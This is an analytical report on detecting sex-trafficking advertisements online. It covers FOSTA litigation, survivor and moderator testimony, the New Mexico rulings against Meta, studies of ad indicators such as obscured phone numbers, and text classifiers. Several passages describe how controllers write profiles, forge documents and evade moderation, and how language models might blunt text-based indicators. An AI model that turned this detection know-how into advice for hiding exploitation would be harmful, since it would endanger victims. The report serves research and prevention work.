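More direct evidence comes from sex workers. According to Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer*, research by Melissa Ditmore and her team confirms that losing access to online communication makes sex workers' lives worse. In the Washington court record, Alex Andrews, who runs a site where sex workers warn each other about violent clients, said that an organisation whose board she sits on had abandoned a new reporting tool because of FOSTA.

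### The constitutional challenge

Andrews was one of five plaintiffs who challenged the law in June 2018. The others were the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive and Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist who lost his Craigslist ads. They argued that the law was vague and restricted far more speech than the Constitution allows. A judge ruled that they had no standing to sue. The D.C. Circuit revived the case in 2020, the judge then upheld the law, and the D.C. Circuit agreed with him in July 2023. A federal court in Texas had already rejected similar arguments in the CityXGuide case.

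The plaintiffs lost, but the judges read the law narrowly, interpreting the ban on assisting or facilitating a trafficking venture as a ban on aiding and abetting the crime. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA* (2023) quotes them as saying that the prostitution offence does not extend to facilitating prostitution more generally, which could include arguing for legalisation or giving information. EFF, a digital rights group that represented the plaintiffs, welcomed the better protection for sex workers and their advocates but said that online intermediaries still faced uncertainty. The ruling is less reassuring for advertising sites, whose owners may well intend to help prostitution take place.

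### Ad counts and victim counts

Neither side can settle the dispute by counting ads. Even an exact count of the people advertised would leave out who controls them.

Suppose 1,000 people in a city advertise on a site, and 50 of them are trafficking victims. The site closes, and 300 people stop advertising. A researcher would count 700 people still advertised, whichever 300 stopped. If all 300 were independent workers, the 700 include all 50 victims, whose share has risen from 5 to about 7 per cent. If the 300 included every victim, none of the 700 is being trafficked.

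## What moderators, site staff and survivors report

Some of the people advertised have described who controlled them and how. Since Backpage closed, the most detailed testimony has come from two British studies. For *Behind the Profile*, the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner interviewed 12 women, recruited through specialist support organisations, who had experienced exploitation linked to adult services websites. Sanders and Keighley interviewed 48 police officers, practitioners and site staff, whom they recruited through the National Crime Agency and police contacts, and then through interviewees' recommendations. They also surveyed 142 people who buy sex. For social media, the main witnesses are former contract moderators traced by journalists and former employees who gave evidence in lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

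### Who writes the profile and answers the messages

Several of the 12 women had no say in their profiles. One didn't know hers existed until the man who set it up had taken her to the first client. Another performed on webcam from a studio in Romania for a UK-based site, without access to the account, the passwords or the money. She later recognised this as trafficking. Traffickers then took her across Europe and sold her in person.

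Controllers often handled the conversations too. One woman's husband wrote her messages, beat her and made her earn all the household's money. Another woman was in a group run by a man who posed as each woman when answering buyers' emails. He then sent her the address and told her what she had supposedly agreed to do. None of the women could read the emails.

A third man had a network of linked profiles for different women, all with the same mobile number. When police arrested him, they found spreadsheets and a large amount of data on his laptop, and prosecutors charged him with controlling and inciting prostitution for gain. In his case, the repeated number pointed to the kind of control moderators usually fear, but one case can't show how often that is true.

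One woman told the Commissioner that her profile presented her as independent and enjoying herself, although what viewers were watching was rape.

Buyers also try to work out who controls a profile. In Sanders and Keighley's survey, 62.7 per cent of respondents said they looked at whether the booking was directly with the worker or through a third party, which was the most common check. A controller who answers in the woman's name passes that check. Fewer buyers, 36.6 per cent, looked for the same phone number in different ads. Nearly three-quarters said they would cancel if they suspected exploitation, but only about a third said they would tell the police.

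Even those figures may make buyers look better than they are. The researchers recruited partly through sites that already cooperated with anti-trafficking work, and a man who knowingly pays for a trafficked woman is unlikely to say so in a questionnaire. Survivors told the Commissioner that buyers on some forums openly discussed which women were trafficked and what they could get away with doing to them.

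### What happens during identity checks

The women described several ways identity checks could fail. One said her husband had altered her identity document in Photoshop and the site accepted it. In other cases a studio or a controller handled the checks. An agency that had offered one woman flexible modelling work took over her account and documents, then posted material she had never approved. She said agencies could register several performers under one name. A woman who joined a site at 16, when she was still a child under the Palermo Protocol, said it never asked her for identification, although a buyer later did to make sure she was 16.

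Stricter checks can also harm the women who go through them. Some sites required a photograph of the woman holding her identity document beside a newspaper or handwritten note, sometimes in a public place. Several men approached one woman while she was having the pictures taken. One survivor suggested that a bank or another trusted identity provider should confirm that an advertiser is an adult, so that she doesn't have to give her documents to a sex site. This would make forgery harder and protect her privacy, but it wouldn't reveal whether someone else was controlling her.

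Survivors described cases in which speaking to the woman also failed to reveal coercion, though it seems a better test. Police visited the premises where one survivor worked and asked the women whether they wanted to be there. They all said yes, and the officers left. Another survivor said that other people sometimes answered her phone and pretended to be her. Women also told the Commissioner that they feared for their children or families if they sought help, so a quick yes may be very weak evidence that a woman is there willingly.

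### How site staff review ads

The five industry interviewees in the Leicester study included people from classified sites, a pornography and streaming site, and a social platform for adult content. Some smaller platforms said that staff checked everything before publication and caught 99 per cent of illicit material. Sanders and Keighley say they took the operators at their word and had no way to verify these claims. The 99 per cent figure is especially doubtful because calculating it requires knowing how much illicit material staff missed.

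Staff said they looked at both the ad and the account behind it. They checked the text for poor English, third-person descriptions and a businesslike tone. They also considered prices, stock photographs, blocked phone numbers and whether one person held several accounts. The researchers caution that such signals also occur in ads by consenting adults.

A free classified site gave the researchers two examples of successful referrals, and in neither did the wording of the ad raise the alarm:

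- In the first, someone used the site's reporting button to say that a woman was being held in a house where there were also small children. Staff collected the email address, phone number and internet address connected to the account and sent them to West Midlands Police. Officers quickly identified the people involved and visited. The police said those people were recently suspected of serious offences against sex workers.
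- In the second, a man phoned customer services about an unrelated problem with an ad he had placed for a woman in London. The agent asked to speak to her, as was standard, and he refused. Staff tried again the next day, and a man refused again. They checked the account's earlier ads and complaints and reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who made an urgent welfare visit.

The site chose both examples, and the accounts include no conviction and no police confirmation of a trafficking victim. But they show what staff can learn from a telephone call or a member of the public, and a better-written ad would have made no difference in either case.

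Police were less impressed with the sites. One constable in the east of England called the relationship transactional, because sites answered his requests but never reported a suspicion to him unprompted. The operators who spoke to the researchers said they did make referrals. Both accounts may be accurate, since operators willing to take part in such a study are probably among the most cooperative.

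Calls to the UK's Modern Slavery Helpline also suggest that outsiders often notice possible exploitation. Between 2017 and 2021 the helpline recorded 130 suspected cases of sexual exploitation involving an adult services website. Members of the community reported 84 of them, buyers reported 30, and victims themselves reported only seven. These figures may not include the sites' own referrals to police.

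### Moderators at Meta

Social media moderators have a different problem, because an offer to sell someone may be in a private message or a post that disappears after a day. Journalist Katie McQue began investigating in 2021 after a tip that child sex trafficking was rising in the United States and that predators were using Facebook and Instagram, according to Human Trafficking Search's *Meta as a “marketplace for predators” says recent investigation*. She and Mei-Ling McNamara searched federal court records and contacted people who had moderated the platforms for outside contractors. In *How Facebook and Instagram Became Marketplaces for Child Sex Trafficking* (2023), they concluded that Meta was struggling to stop criminals from buying and selling children on its services.

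McQue later wrote that the court exhibits included negotiations over teenage girls on Facebook Messenger and pictures advertising victims in Instagram Stories. She said Meta had not detected or flagged any of the crimes in the cases they found. Her account is strong evidence about those cases, but it doesn't show how often Meta detects such crimes overall.

The Guardian's *How Facebook Messenger and Meta Pay are used* reports that two people who moderated content for Meta between 2019 and 2022 said they saw payments they believed were connected to child sex trafficking, but could not raise them with Meta. They could see the transactions, but not necessarily what the money was for. The same article describes a sale of child abuse material over Messenger that came to light because another messaging company, Kik, reported the buyer. Meta replied that it had "responded to valid legal process".

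Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and wellbeing, testified in a deposition that an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation and would be suspended on the 17th. *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, a post on After Babel, a blog highly critical of Meta, says internal documents confirmed this. The post treats the rule as tolerance of trafficking. The violations she named also cover adults selling sex independently, so a lower limit would have removed more of them too. Still, an advertiser with that many chances had little need to disguise an ad, and could learn from each removal what moderators were looking for.

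### New Mexico's case against Meta

Testimony from former employees, internal documents and expert evidence were central to New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. The New Mexico Attorney General alleged in *NM v. Meta et al. Complaint* (2023) that Meta had facilitated human trafficking. KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 a jury found Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and misled the public about risks to young users, including sexual exploitation. The jurors set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, a total of $375 million.

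Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second part of the case without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that he also ordered tighter controls on contact between adults and minors and better review of child abuse reports, under a five-year decree. He decided that federal law prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm or stricter age checks for young children, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta says it will appeal and that the state misrepresented its record. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the appeal to take months, if not years.

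The two decisions offer limited evidence about trafficking ads, despite the size of the payments. The jury considered what Meta had told the public, and the judge considered harm to young people in general, including harm from features designed to keep them online. The reported orders on AI require Meta to prevent chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with children, and to prevent adults from using chatbots to simulate such an exchange with a child.

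### How people respond when a site enforces a rule

The best-supported adaptation is moving the conversation off the site. Survivors told the Commissioner that buyers usually made contact through the site and then switched to WhatsApp, email or text. One woman who reported harassment was told there was not enough evidence to investigate, and she understood that the site took no responsibility for what happened on WhatsApp. Some people may switch just for convenience.

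Changing accounts and phone numbers is also common, at least among buyers. Survivors said that a man they blocked or reported could return with a new profile and a disposable number. Advertisers seem to do something similar, since sites try to block known phone numbers and multiple accounts, but staff did not say how often.

There is less evidence on wording. Staff at the pornography and streaming site told Sanders and Keighley that their list of searches that lead to a warning page was dynamic and had grown to 28,000 entries. But the list covers what visitors search for, not what advertisers write, and it may have grown partly because staff discovered terms that people had been using for years. The Backpage records are more direct evidence of advertisers' wording.

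Most of what police and practitioners told the researchers about advertisers moving between sites was prediction. They were discussing the Online Safety Bill before regulation had taken effect, and worried that advertisers would leave regulated sites for encrypted services or sites that ignored the rules. A detective inspector in the north-east of England thought that closing the sites would only make offenders harder to track.

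Survivors disagreed about whether that was a reason to keep the sites open. One said that traffickers always find a way, but taking away the websites would make it harder for them. Another pointed out that a woman who can't advertise cheaply or for free might have to go back to a pimp to find buyers.

### Whether anyone describes machine-written ads

None of these witnesses reports an ad written by a language model. The Leicester recommendations come closest, listing the use of Google Translate among the signs in an ad's text that sites should flag. So people looking for trafficking already knew about machine translation and treated it as suspicious. Site staff in the study also talked about AI, but as a tool for moderating content.

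Timing explains some of the silence about AI. One practitioner in the Leicester study described Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter as topical. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so at least some of the interviews probably took place when few people had used a chatbot. The two moderators who described suspicious payments had left by the end of 2022. The survivors spoke more recently, but several described events from years earlier.

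Survivors and moderators also may not have been able to tell whether an ad was machine-written. A woman who never saw her profile can't say how the controller wrote it, and a moderator sees only the finished text. The lack of reports is therefore poor evidence that machine-written ads are rare, though it is still a reason not to claim that they are common.

Interviews show how control works much better than profiles do. A researcher could have copied every profile in the group whose controller answered the emails without learning that one man was speaking for all the women. But interviews with 12 survivors can't show how common his method is, especially when support organisations helped to find them. That kind of recruitment is unlikely to reach women still under someone's control, and women who consider their arrangement with a third party fair had no reason to take part. The Commissioner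 says the research does not try to represent all consensual sex workers.

The testimony gives some idea of what a language model would add. The man answering the emails could already speak for the women because he controlled their accounts. A model could let him answer more buyers in the same time or run more profiles, and might improve his English. He would still have to tell each woman where to go and what he had promised the buyer, so she could describe the arrangement to police even if she had never seen the ad.

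## Comparing advertisements with known trafficking cases

Survivors have described how a controller can hide behind a profile, but their accounts do not show which features of an ad distinguish trafficking from independent work. To test this, researchers need ads that other evidence has tied to trafficking, as well as ads for people known not to be victims. Most earlier studies lacked the second group. Researchers assumed that certain features indicated trafficking or asked experts to judge from the ad alone, and developers then trained classifiers on those judgements.

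Lugo-Graulich's *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (2022) started from closed criminal cases. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research agency, funded the work. Her team gathered 318 cases from seven states and had 1,586 ads after removing near-identical copies. NIJ's summary, *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024), reports over 1,600 ads.

### How the researchers classified the ads

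For 114 of the cases, the researchers had police and prosecution files from California, Georgia, Nebraska and Texas. They checked the files for evidence of sex trafficking as defined in US federal law, which requires force, fraud or coercion unless the victim is under 18. They did not rely on the final charge, because prosecutors often accept a guilty plea to a lesser offence. If the evidence in a file was inconclusive, they recorded the outcome as unknown.

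The other 204 cases came from a collection that Greg DeAngelo of Claremont Graduate School built from phone numbers and prosecution charges. The ads in these cases were for massage, and the team could not read the case files, so it analysed massage ads separately. The main results come from 1,263 other ads, of which 964 belonged to trafficking cases, 108 to cases without trafficking and 191 to cases with an unknown outcome.

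The study labeled ads by the case they came from rather than by the person advertised. In one case, a man controlled a trafficking victim, and two other women, whom the researchers did not classify as victims, also worked for him. The available data did not show which of the 46 ads were for which woman. Some of the study's "trafficking ads" may therefore advertise people who were not victims.

The sample also depends on how police find cases. Police Chief Magazine's *Debunking Conventional Wisdom* says police commonly search escort ads to choose cases for sting operations. Investigators told Lugo-Graulich's team that they often looked for signs of youth, so youthful wording may be more common in the sample than in the market.

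### Four features that predicted trafficking

The team tested 27 possible indicators. They came from earlier research, interviews with investigators, and separate focus groups of survivors, sex workers, and criminal justice and victim advocacy staff. Four features of an ad's text predicted trafficking after the researchers adjusted for the others:

- The phone number is written in a way that makes it hard for software to collect.
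- The ad describes the person's ethnicity.
- The wording suggests youth.
- The ad assures buyers that the person is genuine, discreet or independent.

The table below compares these with two features that had the opposite association. The percentages come from simple counts. The odds ratios come from a logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, on 853 ads from 75 cases. A ratio above 1 means trafficking was more likely in this sample when an ad had the feature, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely.

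| Feature of the ad | Share of trafficking ads | Share of non-trafficking ads | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured phone number | 20.4% | 3.7% | 12.67 |
| Ethnicity of the person advertised | 33.3% | 11.1% | 6.54 |
| Wording that suggests youth | 42.6% | 34.3% | 5.81 |
| Assurances of trustworthiness | 25.9% | 18.5% | 5.71 |
| Wording about travel or being new to an area | 34.3% | 61.1% | 0.29 |
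| Available at all hours | 10.9% | 15.7% | 0.08 |

The finding on assurances surprised both the survivors and the professionals. Lugo-Graulich suggests that traffickers use assurances to convince a buyer that the person is willing and that nobody will rob him. The finding also fits the survivor's account of a profile that presented her as independent. In the massage data too, assurances were more common in trafficking ads, appearing in 31 per cent of them and 2 per cent of the others, although there were only 41 others.

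The youth finding needs more caution. NIJ's summary describes the indicator as a suggestion that the person is under 18, but the researchers' category was much wider. It included ordinary compliments about a small build or a playful manner, which independent adults also use to attract customers.

The adjusted ratios for youth and trustworthiness are also much larger than the ratios calculated from the percentages alone, which are about 1.4 and 1.5. Adjusting for other features can reveal a real effect that those features were hiding, but with so few non-trafficking ads, a small change in the sample could also change the result substantially.

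### What the twelvefold figure means

The study reports that an obscured phone number increased the likelihood of trafficking by almost 12 times. The results do not label the underlying number, 12.67, but it is almost certainly an odds ratio. Features that made trafficking less likely have values between 0 and 1, as they would with odds ratios, rather than negative values. The study also reports the 12.67 as significant, but an ordinary coefficient of that size with the stated standard error of 11.80 would not be. The "almost 12 times" is the increase, 12.67 minus 1.

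Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Suppose an ad with an ordinary phone number has a 5 per cent chance of being a trafficking ad, which is odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 12.67 gives about 63 to 95, or a 40 per cent chance. The chance is then eight times as high, rather than 12.67 times, and the ad is still more likely not to involve trafficking.

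The estimate is also very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 79. Only four of the 108 non-trafficking ads had an obscured number, so a few different ads could have changed the result considerably.

The unknown cases add to the doubt because 21.5 per cent of their ads had obscured numbers, slightly more than in the trafficking cases. If none of those cases involved trafficking, the share among non-trafficking ads would rise from under 4 per cent to about 15 per cent, and most of the difference between trafficking and non-trafficking ads would disappear. Among massage ads, there was already hardly any difference.

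Even so, the finding suggests a weakness in trying to avoid detection: an advertiser may stop software from collecting a phone number, but anyone who reads the ad can still see how the number is written. Lugo-Graulich interprets this as traffickers trying to avoid both the software and the police. Independent workers may write numbers this way too, since those in the focus group described constant worry about arrest.

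Screening for obscured phone numbers would miss most trafficking ads, because about four in five had an ordinary number. Only 11 per cent of ads for people known to be minors had an obscured number, compared with 24 per cent of ads for adults.

### Trusted indicators that failed

Wording about travel was more common in the non-trafficking ads, and the odds of trafficking were about 71 per cent lower when an ad included it. Many investigators believe that traffickers move victims often to isolate them and avoid the police. But independent sex workers also tour, and being new or in town briefly helps create demand.

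Ads offering round-the-clock availability, a suspected sign of a trafficker's quotas, were also less likely to involve trafficking, and the researchers concluded that the offer is mostly marketing. Their executive summary says 10 per cent less likely, which appears to be a mistake, because the regression shows odds more than 90 per cent lower.

Several other indicators did not reliably predict trafficking in either direction:

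- **Stated age under 23.** Trafficking victims were on average 2.7 years younger than their ads claimed, while the other people advertised were nearly a year older than theirs. Both groups therefore often gave ages in the same range.
- **Rules for clients.** Some investigators thought these showed a trafficker screening buyers. Sex workers said they set such rules to stay safe.
- **More than one person in an ad.** This can mean that someone controls several victims, or that two people work together for safety.
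- **Prices.** Both groups included them as part of ordinary business.

An indicator that does not reach statistical significance may still be useful. The odds ratio for ads with more than one person was about 3, and a larger study might confirm it. The evidence better supports having police stop treating these features as established signs of trafficking than dismissing the features as useless.

Investigators repeatedly said that a young appearance was the first thing they looked for. Among ads with available photographs, the researchers judged that the person looked young in 9 per cent of the trafficking ads and 26 per cent of the non-trafficking ads. Only 19 non-trafficking ads had available photographs, so the second figure represents five ads. These results are enough to question the investigators' practice, but hardly enough to show that a young appearance makes trafficking less likely.

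No published study appears to have settled these questions with a larger sample. The National Institute of Justice says the results need to be replicated and that police must find corroborating evidence whatever an ad contains.

### The UK's 59 per cent

The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner used a different method on the 62,900 UK ads collected between 4 and 18 January 2026. Software checked each ad against the Sexual Trafficking Identification Matrix (STIM), a list of features thought to suggest exploitation, and counted the matches. The features include a phone number shared by several profiles, references to drug use, wording about being new to an area, claims of a young age, low prices and a wide range of services.

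Fifty-nine per cent of the ads had at least three indicators, and 39 per cent had at least four. Ads with high counts appeared across sites and regions, including outside the major cities.

The Commissioner describes the indicators only as associated with possible exploitation, so the 59 per cent figure does not show how many of the ads were for trafficking victims. To estimate prevalence from the count, researchers would need to investigate a representative sample of ads with three indicators, along with a sample of ads that scored lower, and find out how many in each group involved trafficking.

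An independent worker could easily reach three indicators. National Ugly Mugs says that one person may have several ads because she is touring, uses different names for safety or wants to be more visible on a site. A woman visiting Leeds for a week might post two profiles with the same phone number, mention that she is new to the area and list many services. That would give her three indicators, each with an innocent explanation. The first two come from the same trip, so counting them separately overstates the evidence.

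In the American cases Lugo-Graulich studied, advertisements that mentioned travel, a category that includes wording about being new to an area, were less likely to involve trafficking. The UK market may differ, but a list that adds a point for this wording needs evidence from UK cases.

Sex workers have also criticised how researchers developed the matrix. *Sex Workers As Collateral Damage, Once Again*, a critique by the sex worker collective SWARM, says the researchers interviewed 26 experts but consulted no sex workers, citing a lack of time. It also objects that the researchers accepted a link between sex trafficking and sports events, which SWARM regards as a myth. SWARM is an interested party, but its criticism about consultation is persuasive. In the American study, sex workers gave innocent explanations for several indicators, and many of the results supported those explanations.

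In an earlier UK study, Luca Giommoni, a criminologist at Cardiff University, and his co-author Ikwu found three or more indicators in only 1.7 per cent of roughly 17,000 ads, and none in 19 per cent. Differences in the sites, the indicators and the way software recognised them are a much more plausible explanation for the gap between the studies than trafficking becoming 35 times as common by 2026, which is very unlikely.

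### Whether ads are still useful as leads

Giommoni and Ikwu criticise studies that use only online ads as data but claim, in their titles and research aims, to detect trafficking or to estimate how many apparently independent workers someone else controls. Lugo-Graulich makes a similar criticism of research that inferred force because two sex workers' phone cards were bought at the same time and place.

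Neither study concludes that police should ignore ads. Giommoni and Ikwu propose indicators as a quick first screen, followed by more comprehensive checks. An indicator can be useful for this even if it is wrong more often than right, as long as it finds more trafficking than choosing ads at random would.

Suppose a site has 1,000 ads, of which 50 (5 per cent) involve trafficking. A classifier with 80 per cent recall would flag 40 of those 50. If it also wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the other 950 ads, that would add 95 false positives. About 30 per cent of the 135 flagged ads would then involve trafficking, compared with 5 per cent of all ads on the site, but the classifier would miss 10 trafficking ads and most of the ads it flagged would be false positives.

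An investigator who checked 135 ads at random would expect to find about seven trafficking ads. If she checked the 135 ads flagged by the classifier instead, she would find 40, which could be a good use of a small team's time. But if the site automatically deleted all the flagged ads, 95 of the deletions would be mistakes, and ten trafficking ads would remain.

If only 1 per cent of ads involved trafficking, the same classifier would be right about only 7 or 8 per cent of the ads it flagged. Among the ads with known outcomes in Lugo-Graulich's main sample, about 90 per cent came from trafficking cases, so the classifier would be right about almost 99 per cent of those it flagged. A classifier can therefore do very well on police cases and still be wrong about most of the ads it flags on a real website.

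Ads can also help after an investigation has started. Lugo-Graulich describes a California case in which hotel staff suspected that someone was trafficking a guest. Police recovered her in a sting operation and then identified more victims from ads posted using the perpetrator's email account. Of two other cases described in detail, one began with an interview in a jail and the other with a relative's report of a missing child. In all three, a person raised the first suspicion, and the ads helped establish where the victims had been and who else might be involved.

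### What a wrong flag costs

At the rates in the example, a collection the size of the UK one would contain about 6,000 wrongly flagged ads. The effect on each advertiser depends on whether staff call her, close her account or send her details to the police.

Sex workers have told National Ugly Mugs about sudden account closures, lost income and risks to their private data. The charity, which partners with some sites, supports regulation but wants it to be proportionate. It argues that sex workers are often the first to notice coercion and will report it only if they feel safe. If so, careless flagging could cause investigators to lose information about trafficking. The charity does not say how many accounts sites have closed because of trafficking indicators, so the extent of the harm is unknown.

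Losing a bank account can be worse than losing an ad. *How Conflating Sex Work and Sex Trafficking Harms Sex Workers* (Freedom Network USA, 2025), a guest post on an anti-trafficking network's website, reports that sex workers have had accounts frozen and have had to rely on others to hold their money. Some of them may also be trafficking survivors. The post points out the perverse result that a woman who needs someone else to hold her earnings is easier to exploit. It is about the wider treatment of sex work as trafficking, and does not trace these cases to software that reads ads.

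In *Policing sex work online*, Brown (2024) interviewed 21 sex workers, academics and members of sex worker organisations about police use of AI to flag ads. Participants feared that the software would continue a history of anti-trafficking work that harms sex workers, especially racialised, migrant and transgender people. They also discussed explanations other than trafficking for supposedly suspicious behaviour, such as reposting an ad or changing a phone number.

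These interviews are good evidence of what a developer might overlook, but they do not measure error rates. Participants mostly described harms they expected from proposed systems, and some participants were not sex workers. Brown recommends that developers involve sex workers and learn about the industry before building such tools. This would not eliminate false positives, but it could stop developers from treating ordinary working practices as warning signs.

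The concern about unequal harm also applies to one of the better-supported indicators, descriptions of ethnicity. These predicted trafficking in the American sample, but a site that acted on them would give extra scrutiny to people who mention their ethnicity. In massage ads, descriptions of ethnicity were slightly more common outside the trafficking cases. Using this indicator to open an inquiry is risky, and using it to remove ads automatically would be very hard to justify.

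### Which indicators would survive AI writing

The American study cannot be used to judge how well its indicators work on AI-written ads. The researchers finished their report in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and most of the ads were posted before Backpage closed. One can still reason about which features depend on an advertiser's own wording.

AI writing seems especially likely to obscure the difference in assurances of trustworthiness. A chatbot asked for an appealing profile might add them for anyone, including an independent worker who would not have written them herself, making them more common in both groups of ads. The original difference was only about 26 per cent against 19 per cent, so a small change could hide it. Wording that suggests youth has the same problem, since a model may add or remove flattering adjectives when the advertiser did not ask it to.

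Mentions of ethnicity depend less on style. If the advertiser gives this detail to the model, it will probably stay in the finished text. Travel dates, prices and available hours should also remain, although they were poor signs of trafficking in the American data.

Advertisers don't need a model to rewrite their contact details, so an obscured phone number would remain a signal as long as they kept trying to hide numbers from software. The signal would disappear if sites collected every number in a separate field and rejected unusual formats, but the sites would then have the numbers themselves, which are much more useful to police.

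One sex worker in Lugo-Graulich's focus groups said that, in her experience, five signs indicate trafficking only when they all appear together: large numbers of ads on cheap sites, moves every few days by someone without the means to travel alone, one phone number for several women moving together, the same wording in different women's ads, and poor writing. A language model could easily remove the last two. A rule that required all five would then fail, even if the first three, which depend on what people do and pay for, were still present.

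The UK matrix relies less on prose. Shared phone numbers, low prices and long lists of services would look much the same in an AI-written ad, so the matrix's scores might barely change. That would not make the matrix more accurate, because an indicator that also fits independent workers would still fit them if AI wrote the ad.

Measuring the effect of AI writing on detection would require recent ads from solved cases, a comparison group of ads for people who were not victims, and reliable information about which ads a model had written. The UK collection is recent enough to contain generated ads, but it lacks case outcomes. When police seize a trafficker's phone or laptop, they could help by asking for permission to keep any drafts and chatbot records for research.

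## Experiments with software that reads ad text

Researchers had been training software to flag trafficking ads for years before Lugo-Graulich's team checked the common indicators against closed cases. The training required thousands of labelled ads, and most of the labels were based on an expert's opinion of the ad or on a phone number that someone had connected with trafficking.

### How a text classifier is built

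Once developers have collected and labelled their ads, they turn the text into numbers, because a classifier can only calculate. The simplest way is to count words. A common refinement, called TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection:

score of a word in an ad = (times it appears ÷ words in the ad) × log(ads in the collection ÷ ads containing the word)

Suppose a word appears once in a 50-word ad. Its score is about 0.09 if 100 of the 10,000 ads in the collection contain it, and about 0.002 if 9,000 do. A rare word therefore scores much higher, whether or not it is related to trafficking.

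Word counts treat two spellings of the same word as unrelated. Word vectors partly solve this by giving each word a list of numbers based on the words around it in a large number of ads, so words that people use in the same way get similar lists. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can also give the same word different numbers in different sentences. Unlike the models behind chatbots, BERT analyses text and does not write it.

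During training, the software adjusts the weight it gives each number until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Developers set aside some labelled ads, often a fifth, to test how the classifier handles ads it has not seen. The test ads have the same kind of label as the training ads, so if the labels are opinions, a perfect test result means only that the software matched the labellers' opinions on every test ad.

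### Labels from expert opinion

People who label ads for signs of trafficking may not agree with each other. Alvari, Shakarian and Snyder (2016), in *A Non-Parametric Learning Approach to Identify Online Human Trafficking*, started with 20,822 Backpage ads and kept 999 that had at least one supposed sign of trafficking. A police officer and a trafficking survivor each labelled the same 150 of these. The officer marked 38 as trafficking and the survivor marked 139, but both marked only 31 of the same ads. If each had picked that many ads at random, they would have shared about 35 on average.

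The researchers trained their software on these labels and ran it on the other 849 ads. It flagged 145, and the experts confirmed 134 of them, for a reported precision of 92 per cent. But the survivor had marked 93 per cent of the original sample as trafficking, so if the survivor's agreement was enough to confirm an ad, flagging ads at random would have scored about as well.

A larger collection, Trafficking-10k, became the standard test for later software. Tong, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models*. Three experts judged whether each of its more than 10,000 ads seemed suspicious, on a seven-step scale from "Certainly no" to "Certainly yes". On 1,000 ads that all three labelled, pairs of them agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. Their agreement with two police officers, who labelled smaller samples, averaged only 62 per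 cent.

Tong and colleagues suggest that the officers knew only local ads, while the experts had worked on cases across the United States. Another possible explanation is that the experts had learned the same habits, since collaborators at Marinus Analytics did the labelling. Neither group knew what an investigation of each ad would have found.

The experts marked about a third of the ads as suspicious. The table shows, in per cent, how well several methods reproduced those judgements. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

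| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 keywords supplied by police | 75.5 | 46.8 | 57.8 |
| Average of the ad's word vectors | 79.2 | 50.6 | 61.7 |
| Neural network, text only | 69.8 | 62.3 | 65.8 |
| Neural network, text and photographs | 71.4 | 62.2 | 66.5 |
| Human | 76.7 | 70.9 | 73.7 |

The police keywords were fairly precise but missed more than half of the ads the experts found suspicious. The text-only network missed fewer but was somewhat less precise, and adding photographs barely helped.

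Later software did only slightly better. *Sex Trafficking Detection with Ordinal Regression Neural Networks* (2019) treated the seven answers as ordered steps and raised accuracy from 80 to about 82 per cent. *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (Rodriguez Perez, 2023) reviewed results on a simpler yes-or-no version of the dataset and found F1 scores between 63.5 and 69.6. The highest came from *Identification and detection of human trafficking using language models* (2019), which used only text. The labels may be limiting these scores, because software cannot consistently match judgements on which the experts disagree.

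### Labels from phone numbers

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the Memex programme to build search tools for difficult parts of the web. *Always Lurking* (Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2017) describes three years of work on the programme's trafficking software. The team copied ads and buyers' reviews, then extracted details such as phone numbers, dates and locations. Police partners supplied phone numbers and other identifiers from known or suspected trafficking cases, and the team labelled matching ads as positive.

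Negative examples were harder to find because the experts hired to label them produced only a limited number. The team therefore picked groups of other ads at random and assumed that few involved trafficking. The positive ads came from places where the police partners worked, while the random ads came from everywhere, so a classifier trained on both sets might learn to flag the names of certain cities instead of signs of trafficking.

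The team also found that, of the 601,051 labelled ads, 57 per cent of those from Backpage were positive, compared with 50 per cent of those from other sites. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was below 0.00001, but in a collection of this size even a trivial gap would be statistically significant. The bias towards certain locations seems more worrying, although Hundman and colleagues do not measure how much it affected the classifier.

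Repeated ads caused another problem, because software can score well by remembering an ad if copies of it are in both the training set and the test set. The team planned to keep related ads in the same set, choose random ads from a similar mix of sites and places, and remove location words where possible. It also favoured simpler models whose weights people could inspect. The paper reports no accuracy score and says bias made it difficult to compare and validate models.

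Police told the developers that they wanted specific clues more than a single risk score. The team began adding these clues to DIG, a search system that more than 200 US law enforcement agencies were using. The paper credits DIG and other Memex tools with contributing to at least three trafficking prosecutions in a year, and reports that more than 25 victims were rescued. This is better evidence of practical value than any test score, but it concerns tools that helped investigators search, so it does not show that the risk score worked.

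In *Context-specific language modeling for human trafficking detection from online advertisements* (2019), Shahrokh Esfahani, Cafarella and colleagues also labelled ads by phone number. Their database of victims' numbers had been compiled without direct reference to the ads, so an ad's label did not depend on whether it sounded suspicious. They matched the numbers to 4,385 ads from early 2017 and added random ads to make about 10,000. They removed all numbers from the text before training so the classifier could not memorise phone numbers.

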